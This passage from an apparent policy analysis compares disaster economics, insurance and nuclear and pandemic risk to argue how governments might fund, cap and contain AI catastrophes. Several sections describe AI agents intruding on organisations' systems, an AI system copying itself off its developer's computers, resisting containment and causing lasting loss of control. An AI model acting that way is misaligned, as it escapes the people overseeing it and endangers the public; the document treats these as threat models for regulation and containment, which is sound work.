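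According to *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, recovery money in rich countries comes from insurance, savings, the government and commercial lenders. In poor countries people depend more on relatives and charity, and recovery is slower. Delay can make a loss permanent. A banana plantation, for example, takes several years to re-establish, and by then its customers may have signed long contracts with another grower.

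Most of this money depends on the state. A government needs revenue, or lenders who trust it to raise some later, and insurance is of little use without courts that can make insurers pay. *How Do Institutions Affect the Impact of Natural Disasters?* (Bos, Gröschl and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Breckner and others which found that insurance reduced the economic harm from disasters mainly in countries with good institutions. Even full insurance may not be enough for a very poor country. WhoWhatWhy's *The Role of Insurance in Climate Adaptation* describes a study in which Haiti's government could not cope with the lost economic growth even if insurance covered every damaged asset.

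Bos and colleagues also compared 3,420 disasters in 159 countries, allowing for the physical strength of each one. Countries with more effective governments came closer to the best results that any country achieved. The better performers had fewer deaths but slightly more property damage. In an average disaster, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency saved one life and protected four other people, at a cost of $8 million in property. That is a good trade for a country that can afford to rebuild. (Tol's finding about income taxes concerns deaths, so it is not evidence about compensation.)

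### Spending before and after a disaster

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares American counties' disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

They found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so the saving per dollar was

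**(0.01 × 0.105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37**

They put the total saving at about $15 when later cycles are included, allowing for interest and wear. The estimate compares each county with itself over time, and Tol's tax-revenue results did not hold up under that kind of comparison. It is imprecise, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the saving in one cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next project a government funds may be less useful than the ones it has already chosen.

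Relief spending had no significant effect on later damage in that study, but *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) found some benefit from spending by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. A 1 per cent increase in spending on risk reduction and warnings cut hurricane losses by 0.21 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in spending on recovery and clean-up cut them by 0.12 per cent. Recovery money may help because new buildings are often better designed than the ones they replace. If the recovery budget is the larger of the two, these percentages understate the advantage of acting early, because a 1 per cent increase in recovery spending costs more.

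Both studies measured damage rather than how quickly people recovered, so they leave out much of what relief is for. They support moving some money from relief to preparedness, but not abolishing relief.

Healy and Malhotra find that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but they detect no reward for preparedness spending. They estimate that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by 0.77 percentage points. In a separate national calculation, they estimate that a 1 per cent increase in relief, about $122 million per election cycle, gained the party about 4,500 votes, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not shared benefits such as clearing debris. This gives some empirical support to Ihori and McGuire's suspicion that governments spend too much on softening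 losses and too little on preventing them, though for a different reason.

Living through a disaster may not change voters' minds about preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that found people opposed this spending because they knew little about its benefits, not because they had never experienced a disaster. If voters treat AI the same way, a government could gain more politically from compensating the victims of an AI catastrophe than from funding a regulator that prevented one, though nobody has tested this.

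### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

The victims could sue the developer, but *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that ordinary liability law will not be enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations.

Even a court that worked perfectly could not collect more than the liable company had. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the company has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. If a model helped cause a pandemic on that scale, the losses would be about 76 times Anthropic's cash, and the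 company's suppliers might have claims on the same money.

The ceiling also weakens deterrence for the most severe disasters. The threat of lawsuits gives a company with $131 billion no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $10 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it.

Insurance adds little. OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at about $300 million, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Anthropic also warned investors that its policies might not provide enough cover for a catastrophic AI incident, and that insurers might lack the capacity to provide it (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic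 AI-related incident'*, 2026).

The businesses that use AI are losing cover too. Many standard policies neither include nor exclude generative AI because insurers wrote them before it became common. American lawsuits over generative AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and insurers began to protect themselves. *The coverage gap* explains that in January 2026 the company that drafts standard wording for most American commercial insurers published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

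Insurers' retreat from AI risk is only partial. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, explicit exclusion and wording that doesn't mention the threat. The insurer CFC added AI to seven of its product lines in June. But CSIS found that specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

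Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, and the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion. The average payout is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments of the large models that other AI products depend on. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not a failure that led to thousands of claims at once.

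A sudden withdrawal of insurance can also make a disaster more expensive. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the 11 September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lives and property lost. They attribute most of the rest to fear, but insurers added to the cost by excluding terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so flights and major construction projects stopped. The federal government eventually agreed to share the risk, and insurers returned. A government with good credit can make such a promise quickly, which can limit the economic damage even after the physical damage is done.

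### The nuclear model

Most proposals for a public backstop draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear power stations. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the Act imposed strict liability on reactor operators, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Nuclear liability schemes also require operators to carry financial cover, so they cannot save money by going without it.

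The first $500 million or so comes from ordinary insurers and the next $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps liability at the insurance available to the industry, so victims of a larger accident would depend on the government for the rest. The split would be roughly as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Cost of the accident | Insurers | Industry | Left to the government |
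|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 13 | 86.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 13 | 9,986.5 |

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI and introduce it in stages. Trout and colleagues suggest several layers of private money below the public one. Developers could own a mutual insurer, which would use all members' contributions to pay for one member's catastrophe. Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors, who would earn high interest but lose their money if the catastrophe happened. These bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

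AI developers could cover a much larger share of losses than the nuclear industry does. Split among five frontier developers, the nuclear figure of $13 billion comes to $2.6 billion each, or about 2 per cent of Anthropic's cash. Copying the nuclear figures would therefore leave taxpayers to pay for losses that the companies could afford.

Other parts of the nuclear scheme fit AI less well. A reactor accident happens at a known place with a known operator, whereas outside researchers took 129 days to link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Collecting from a foreign developer whose model anyone can download would also be hard. No American reactor accident has drawn on the second layer, so even the nuclear scheme is largely untested against a catastrophe.

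### Backstops and the incentive to prevent harm

A developer that knows taxpayers will cover its worst losses has less reason to prevent them. Suppose it has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying. But if the developer had to pay only the first $13.5 billion, the safeguard would save it an average of just $6.75 million a year, and the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

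A premium can restore the incentive. If the government charges the developer the expected cost of the public layer, the premium is $86.5 million a year without the safeguard and $43.25 million with it. The developer then saves the full $50 million and buys the safeguard.

The government's two existing backstops illustrate the difference. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism scheme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness, while Price-Anderson has brought in modest net revenue. They add that developers already have some free cover even without a formal backstop, because governments rescue important industries and disaster victims anyway. A formal scheme would at least let the state charge for that cover and demand better security in return.

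An insurer's conditions can have some of the same effects as its premiums. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers can insist on adversarial testing, monitoring and an incident plan, much as they insist on smoke detectors. But CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check whether customers had the protections they claimed. The optimists also have a stake in AI insurance, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a lead writer who works for a company that specialises in it.

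The example also assumes that somebody knows the chance is one in 1,000 and that the safeguard halves it. Current estimates of AI risk are not that reliable, and a premium based on a bad estimate rewards the wrong precautions. A regulator that tests models could help, and Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests. Until such scores are dependable, making developers bear a large first layer of losses is safer than relying on premiums to be accurate.

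### Losses that money cannot repair

Money can repair many of the losses an AI incident might cause. A hospital can replace its computers, a bank can refund stolen deposits and a government can pay wages while a factory is closed. This works as long as the rest of the economy can supply the money and the goods. A loss of $10 trillion is more than the US federal government spends in a year. To cover it, the government would have to borrow, and lenders would have to believe future taxpayers could repay them.

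Compensation for deaths supports the families but does not reduce the death toll, so it cannot keep an incident below California's threshold for casualties. If a thief copies a model's weights, public money can help protect the likely targets, but it cannot recall the copies. A lasting loss of control over AI systems might leave no working government or insurer to pay anyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

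A developer will never pay damages for a catastrophe that destroys the courts, so the threat of damages cannot deter the developer from risking one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and contributor to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, therefore proposes larger punitive damages after near misses. If an incident causes $1 million of harm but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the expected loss was about $1 billion, and the court could charge the developer that amount while it can still pay. Scholars disagree about whether this would do more good than harm, partly because punitive damages make a risk harder to insure. The court would also have to estimate how bad the near miss could have been.

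## Size: whether AI incidents have an upper limit

The harm an AI near miss could have caused may have no clear limit. A flood stops growing when the rain ends or the water reaches higher ground, but an AI system might copy itself to new computers, cross borders in seconds and use a single flaw against every organisation that runs the same software. A state's success in making floods less deadly is a poor guide to what it could do about AI incidents if they have no natural limit.

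### Incidents that stay local and incidents that spread

The objection does not fit the incidents recorded in 2026. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of a few organisations and, as far as is known, did little damage. An incident like that is limited to what the agents can reach before their developer stops them, but other kinds could grow much larger.

| Kind of incident | What limits its size |
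|---|---|
| Agents running on their developer's computers | What they can reach before the developer stops them |
| An attack through one flaw in common software | The number of systems with the flaw, and what those systems control |
| A pathogen that someone designed with AI | The number of people it can infect |
| An AI system that copies itself | The number of computers that can run it |
| A lasting loss of control over AI | Possibly nothing short of human extinction |

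The three middle rows do have limits, but they are far above anything on record and depend partly on policy. If hospitals buy software from ten suppliers instead of one, a single flaw reaches fewer of them. A model that needs a rack of advanced chips can copy itself to fewer places than one that runs on a laptop.

Some natural hazards also lack a clear upper limit. As towns grow behind a levee, the worst possible flood can do more damage, and a biological virus copies itself and crosses borders. For AI incidents that spread, a pandemic is a closer comparison than a flood.

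### Fewer incidents, smaller losses or a cap

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for most of the total. The simplest model is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution:

**chance that an incident's loss exceeds x = x^(−a)**

Here x is the size of a loss as a multiple of the smallest loss that counts, and a controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 0.6, about one incident in 16 exceeds 100 times the minimum and about one in 4,000 exceeds a million times the minimum. If a is 1.5, the figures are one in 1,000 and one in a billion.

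Halving the number of incidents halves the rate of losses above any size. Halving every loss works differently. An incident now exceeds x only if it would have exceeded 2x before, so the chance becomes

**(2x)^(−a) = 2^(−a) × x^(−a)**

When a is 0.6, halving every loss multiplies the rate of large losses by 2^(−a), or 0.66. That cuts the rate by only a third, so halving the number of incidents works better. When a is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.35, and halving every loss works better. The two are equally effective when a is 1. In the heavy-tailed case, where a is 0.6, a state would have to cut every loss by about 68 per cent to match the effect of halving the number of incidents.

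(Measured by average loss, the two policies tie, since each halves the total. Shrinking every loss catches up because it also halves the largest loss possible.)

A cap is a third option. Suppose containment stops every incident that reaches a size C. For any a other than 1, the average loss is then

**average loss = 1 + (C^(1−a) − 1) ÷ (1 − a)**

| | a = 0.6 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of large losses after halving the number of incidents | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
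| Rate of large losses after halving every loss | × 0.66 | × 0.35 |
| Average loss with a cap of 1,000,000 | 626 | 3.0 |
| Average loss with a cap of 1,000 | 38 | 2.9 |

With the heavy tail, lowering the cap from 1,000,000 to 1,000 removes 94 per cent of the average loss, although only 1.6 per cent of incidents would have exceeded 1,000. With the thinner tail, the same change removes about 2 per cent. A reliable cap is therefore more valuable if the objection about unlimited size is right.

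Preventing that same 1.6 per cent of incidents would cut the average further, to about 22. But a regulator can rarely tell in advance which incidents will become enormous, whereas containment only requires acting on incidents that are already growing.

Most measures that reduce severity don't cap the total harm. Backup power might halve the harm that each cyberattack does to a hospital, but an attack that reaches a thousand times as many hospitals still does a thousand times the harm. A cap, like a firebreak, limits how far the damage can spread. Examples would be networks separated so that no single intruder can reach them all, or a limit on how many computers an agent can use, set so that the agent cannot change it.

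A cap also has to hold nearly every time. The chain of 12 capabilities that each work 90 per cent of the time succeeds in only 28 per cent of cases. If containment succeeded that often, the average loss in the heavy-tailed example would fall from 626 to about 460, compared with 38 if the cap always held, and the worst case would be unchanged. The average would fall by less if containment failed most often in the largest incidents, as it would against an AI system that resists.

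### How little the AI record can settle

That calculation depends on a, and the AI record is too short to estimate it. Suppose the four incidents linked to OpenAI's agents in 2026 were random draws from a power law. The chance that none of them exceeded 100 times the minimum loss would be 77 per cent if a were 0.6, and 99.6 per cent if a were 1.5. Four small incidents would therefore be likely under either value.

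Data on more incidents would make the estimate of a more precise, but only slowly. Its standard error is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 25 incidents and an estimate of 1.0, the 95 per cent range would run from about 0.6 to 1.4, which is too wide to show whether preventing incidents or reducing their losses would do more. The 25 incidents would also have to be comparable, and one involving last year's models may be a poor guide to what this year's can do.

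Missing data also create a bias. If a regulator hears about few of the small incidents, the tail looks heavier than it is. Counting only large losses reduces this bias but leaves even fewer incidents to analyze.

The alternative is to build a model of how an incident might unfold and estimate the probability of each step. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Such estimates are easy to produce when losses have a heavy tail, because the average loss depends on a maximum that nobody has observed. In the example with a at 0.6, an analyst who assumes a largest possible loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000,000 lowers the estimated average loss by about 60 per cent.

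### Nuclear power: rarer accidents and a heavier tail

Nuclear power has a much longer record. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, put a dollar cost on accidents and incidents around the world and studied how their frequency and cost had changed. They concentrated on events that cost at least $20 million because records of smaller ones are less complete.

The rate of those accidents per reactor has fallen since the 1970s. It dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, then levelled off at about 0.003 a year, or just over one accident a year across all the world's reactors. The median cost of an accident also fell, by a factor of about 3.5, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives a median of $283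 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards.

But the largest accidents became more costly. Before 1980, losses became rarer quickly as their size increased, but afterwards costs followed a power law with exponent a between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues also found signs that the very largest accidents are bigger than the power law predicts. They call these "dragon kings" and associate them with runaway disasters, in which one failure sets off others. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), a summary of the work, describes nuclear accidents as "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity".

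Wheatley and colleagues' estimate of future losses depends heavily on the assumed maximum. In the 2015 version, the expected loss for the nuclear industry is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst could cost ten times as much. They saw no sign in the data that accidents had reached a maximum.

There is little evidence that regulators stopped the small accidents and made the big ones worse. The 2015 comparison used 44 accidents from before 1980 and 59 from after, and two of the later ones dominate the costs. Neither happened in the United States, whose regulator drew up an action plan after Three Mile Island. Data pooled from reactors worldwide cannot show how a strict regulator affected severity in its own country. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in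 the median.

NEI Nuclear Notes' *Need A Little Soap To Clean Off the "Dirt"* (2011), a post on an industry group's blog, complained that Sovacool's earlier work lumped minor incidents together with accidents. That matters little to the later estimates of the tail, which leave out anything below $20 million. A better objection, which the 2015 version discusses, is that engineers change the plants after every major accident, so old accidents are a poor guide to today's risk. The 2015 version replies that insurers' customers also learn from their mistakes, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the losses. That is a fair answer for the frequency of accidents, which has been roughly steady for decades. It is less convincing for the tail, because too few enormous accidents have happened to show whether the reforms after Fukushima worked.

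Other researchers doubt that the industry has learned much. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, looked only at accidents in which a reactor core melted. They estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning effect, depending on the database. Core melts are so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to detect, so this result may not contradict the falling frequency of $20 million accidents.

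Near misses are more plentiful. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used them to estimate how often reactor cores suffer damage. For each near miss, analysts estimate the chance that it would have damaged the core if other things had also gone wrong. Adding up those chances gives the number of accidents to expect:

**expected accidents ≈ sum of the chances that each near miss would have become one**

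Accident frequency can be estimated by adding up the chances that near misses would have become accidents. Twenty near misses with a 1 per cent chance each and two with a 10 per cent chance count as 0.4 accidents, even if no accident happened. By this method, the frequency of core damage in American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The 2018 paper, one of whose writers works at a nuclear plant, attributes the fall to refits and lessons from the regulator's action plan. This is some of the best evidence that a capable regulator can make severe accidents rarer, but it is not evidence about their size. The paper warns that the risk remains heavy-tailed and that the potential severity of accidents must also come down.

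An AI regulator could use the same method if developers had to report near misses, and it would learn much sooner than if it waited for catastrophes. It would also need a good model of how a small incident turns into a large one. Nuclear engineers have worked on such models for decades, but the American regulator's models failed to capture 30 per cent of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

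Prevention can also target the largest incidents directly. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) examines a larger collection of near misses and again finds a power law with a runaway group at the top. It attributes 95 per cent of the risk to exogenous factors, or causes outside the system, and calculates that new designs focused on these could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years of worldwide operation. The equivalent for AI would be to identify the causes that could produce the largest incidents and work on those first, even if they account for few recorded incidents.

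### COVID-19: a hazard that copies itself

A virus is a better comparison than a reactor for the AI incidents that worry people most, because it copies itself and spreads across borders. Once COVID-19 was spreading around the world, no single government could prevent the pandemic. Each government could only limit how many of its people caught the disease and how many of those died.

The harm from COVID-19 varied widely between countries. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, estimated that by September 2021 there had been one infection per 1,000 people in China and 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan. Deaths per 1,000 infections ranged from 0.5 in Singapore to 16.6 in Portugal, largely because some populations are much older than others. The virus could in principle reach everybody, but it did not do so in every country.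 Some of this success was temporary, as China's large wave came after the study ended, but the delay gave scientists time to develop vaccines.

The Global Health Security Index had rated 195 countries in October 2019, just before the pandemic, so researchers could check whether preparation explained the differences. The index scores each country from 0 to 100 on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on its health system, its commitment to international rules and its wider vulnerability to biological threats.

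After adjusting for things such as age and income, Bollyky and colleagues found no link between the index and either infections or deaths per infection. Infections were lower where people trusted the government and each other more, and where there was less corruption. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people to Denmark's level in every country below it would have prevented about 40 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

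A year later another team reached a more favourable conclusion about the index. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared 183 countries using excess deaths, the number above what would have been normal, so that countries which missed many COVID-19 deaths would not look successful. They also adjusted for age:

**mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate**

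Better-prepared countries had slightly more deaths before the age adjustment (a correlation of +0.11) and fewer after it (−0.39). With income held constant, scoring 20 points higher on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

The result is fragile, as it did not appear when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which they say depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Their main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, so some scores may reflect what governments did after the pandemic began. They used the 2019 edition only as a check. According to the GHS Index website, the researchers included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the index.

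The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Both used estimates from the same American institute, but to answer different questions. A country could have slightly fewer infections and slightly fewer deaths per infection, neither clearly different from average, and still have noticeably fewer deaths overall. Poor records also hide the benefits of preparation. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a score ten points higher on the index was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths after 300 days. Correcting for missing data changed this to 7 per cent fewer deaths, and adjusting for age made it 10 per cent fewer, though only the last figure was close to statistical significance.

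*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that in the larger EU countries and Britain, higher preparedness scores correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic (+0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55). This is consistent with preparation helping more in a long emergency than in its first weeks, although the sample is small. Wealth complicates all such comparisons. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026), a study of selected countries, richer countries tended to have fewer excess deaths, and adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking.

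The details of the 2023 study are more useful for AI than the overall score. Deaths correlated most strongly with government effectiveness (−0.60). They had almost no correlation with the score for emergency response operations (−0.03), and their correlation with the score for rehearsing response plans was weak and not statistically significant (−0.12). These correlations do not adjust for income, but they are a reason to doubt that a country with good AI emergency plans on paper will cope well.

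Plans can also fail because they are too specific. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

### When the worst outcome is extinction

Even the worst pandemics on record left most people alive. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg write that a catastrophe would kill everyone only if it started, grew to a global scale and then reached every group of survivors. They match each stage with a layer of defence: prevention stops catastrophes from starting, response stops them from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive when a catastrophe does become global.

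**chance of extinction = chance a catastrophe starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then kills everyone**

If the three chances are 10, 20 and 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent. *Defense in depth*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that halving any one of them halves the total. But a cut of one percentage point reduces the total more when the chance being cut is smaller. Lowering the first chance from 10 to 9 per cent cuts the total by a tenth, while lowering the last from 5 to 4 per cent cuts it by a fifth. A government should not necessarily spend equally on each layer, since halving one chance may cost far more than halving another. Prevention also stops catastrophes that would have killed millions but not everyone, a benefit the formula leaves out.

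The layers can interfere with each other like the dikes in the example of the hundred floods. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI incidents would become global whatever anyone did, and the other 90 are easy to stop. A regulator that prevents 50 of the easy ones halves the number of incidents, but the chance that a remaining incident becomes global doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The chance of extinction does not change. Prevention lowers that chance only if it stops some of the incidents that later defences could not.

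Governments can easily overlook small probabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks with an estimated probability below one in 100,000 a year. That would exclude a one-in-200,000 annual chance of killing 60 million people, which amounts to an average of 300 deaths a year.

Extinction has no degrees of severity, so a regulator can only lower its probability. Whether doing so counts as making incidents rarer or less damaging depends on when an incident begins. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers on Monday and spreads to three countries on Tuesday, and officials shut down the last copy on Wednesday. The officials save the same people however an incident is defined. They limit the incident's severity if it began on Monday, but they prevent an incident if only a worldwide loss of control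 counts as one.

The more useful convention is to date an incident from the first time the system acts outside its permitted limits. Officials then get credit for stopping a potentially enormous incident while it is small, and the record shows how far it got. This convention also makes clear that response and resilience, two of the three defences against extinction, work by limiting an incident that has already begun.

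The pilot study of government capabilities supports the same conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues compared existential scenarios with globally catastrophic but survivable ones. The only capabilities needed solely in the existential scenarios were forms of containment: cutting off computing power, models, systems already in use and the infrastructure they run on. The finding is tentative because it rests on only seven existential scenarios. If it holds, the worst cases require powers that most AI regulators lack.
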